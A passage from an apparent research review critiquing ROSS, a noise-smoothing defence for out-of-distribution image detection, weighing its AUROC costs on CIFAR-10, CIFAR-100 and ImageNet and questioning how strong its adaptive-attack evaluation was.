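### The price of smoothing, and attacks aimed at ROSS

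Noise strong enough to weaken an attack also hides the detail that distinguishes familiar images from novel ones. Stoica and colleagues measured this trade-off for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10.

| Noise, standard deviation | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, novel images raised by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 50.46 |

Stoica and colleagues use 0.1 and call the sacrifice minimal. But plain GEN had an average AUROC of 90.30% on CIFAR-10 in the PRO paper, so smoothing lowers AUROC by five to six points without an attack. On CIFAR-100, the drop is about ten points, from 80.2% to 69.8%. On ImageNet, AUROC barely falls, but they report no attack tests there.

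The main attack tests also favour ROSS, because the attacks target the base score and ignore the smoothing. An appendix describes an adaptive attack that targets ROSS itself and averages over the random noise. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving AUROC about three points higher. Stoica and colleagues argue that averaging is known to help attackers only when the noise is much stronger, and that the gradient of the base score gives a more precise direction. They add that attackers without access to the network's gradients could not reliably degrade ROSS with changes of up to 8/255.

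This result is only modestly reassuring. An attacker who knows about ROSS can always use the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse than the ordinary one was probably not the best available. The test also used five noisy copies instead of 25, a perturbation size of 4/255 instead of 8/255, and only CIFAR-10. ROSS's AUROCs under attack are therefore best read as upper limits on its performance against a determined attacker.
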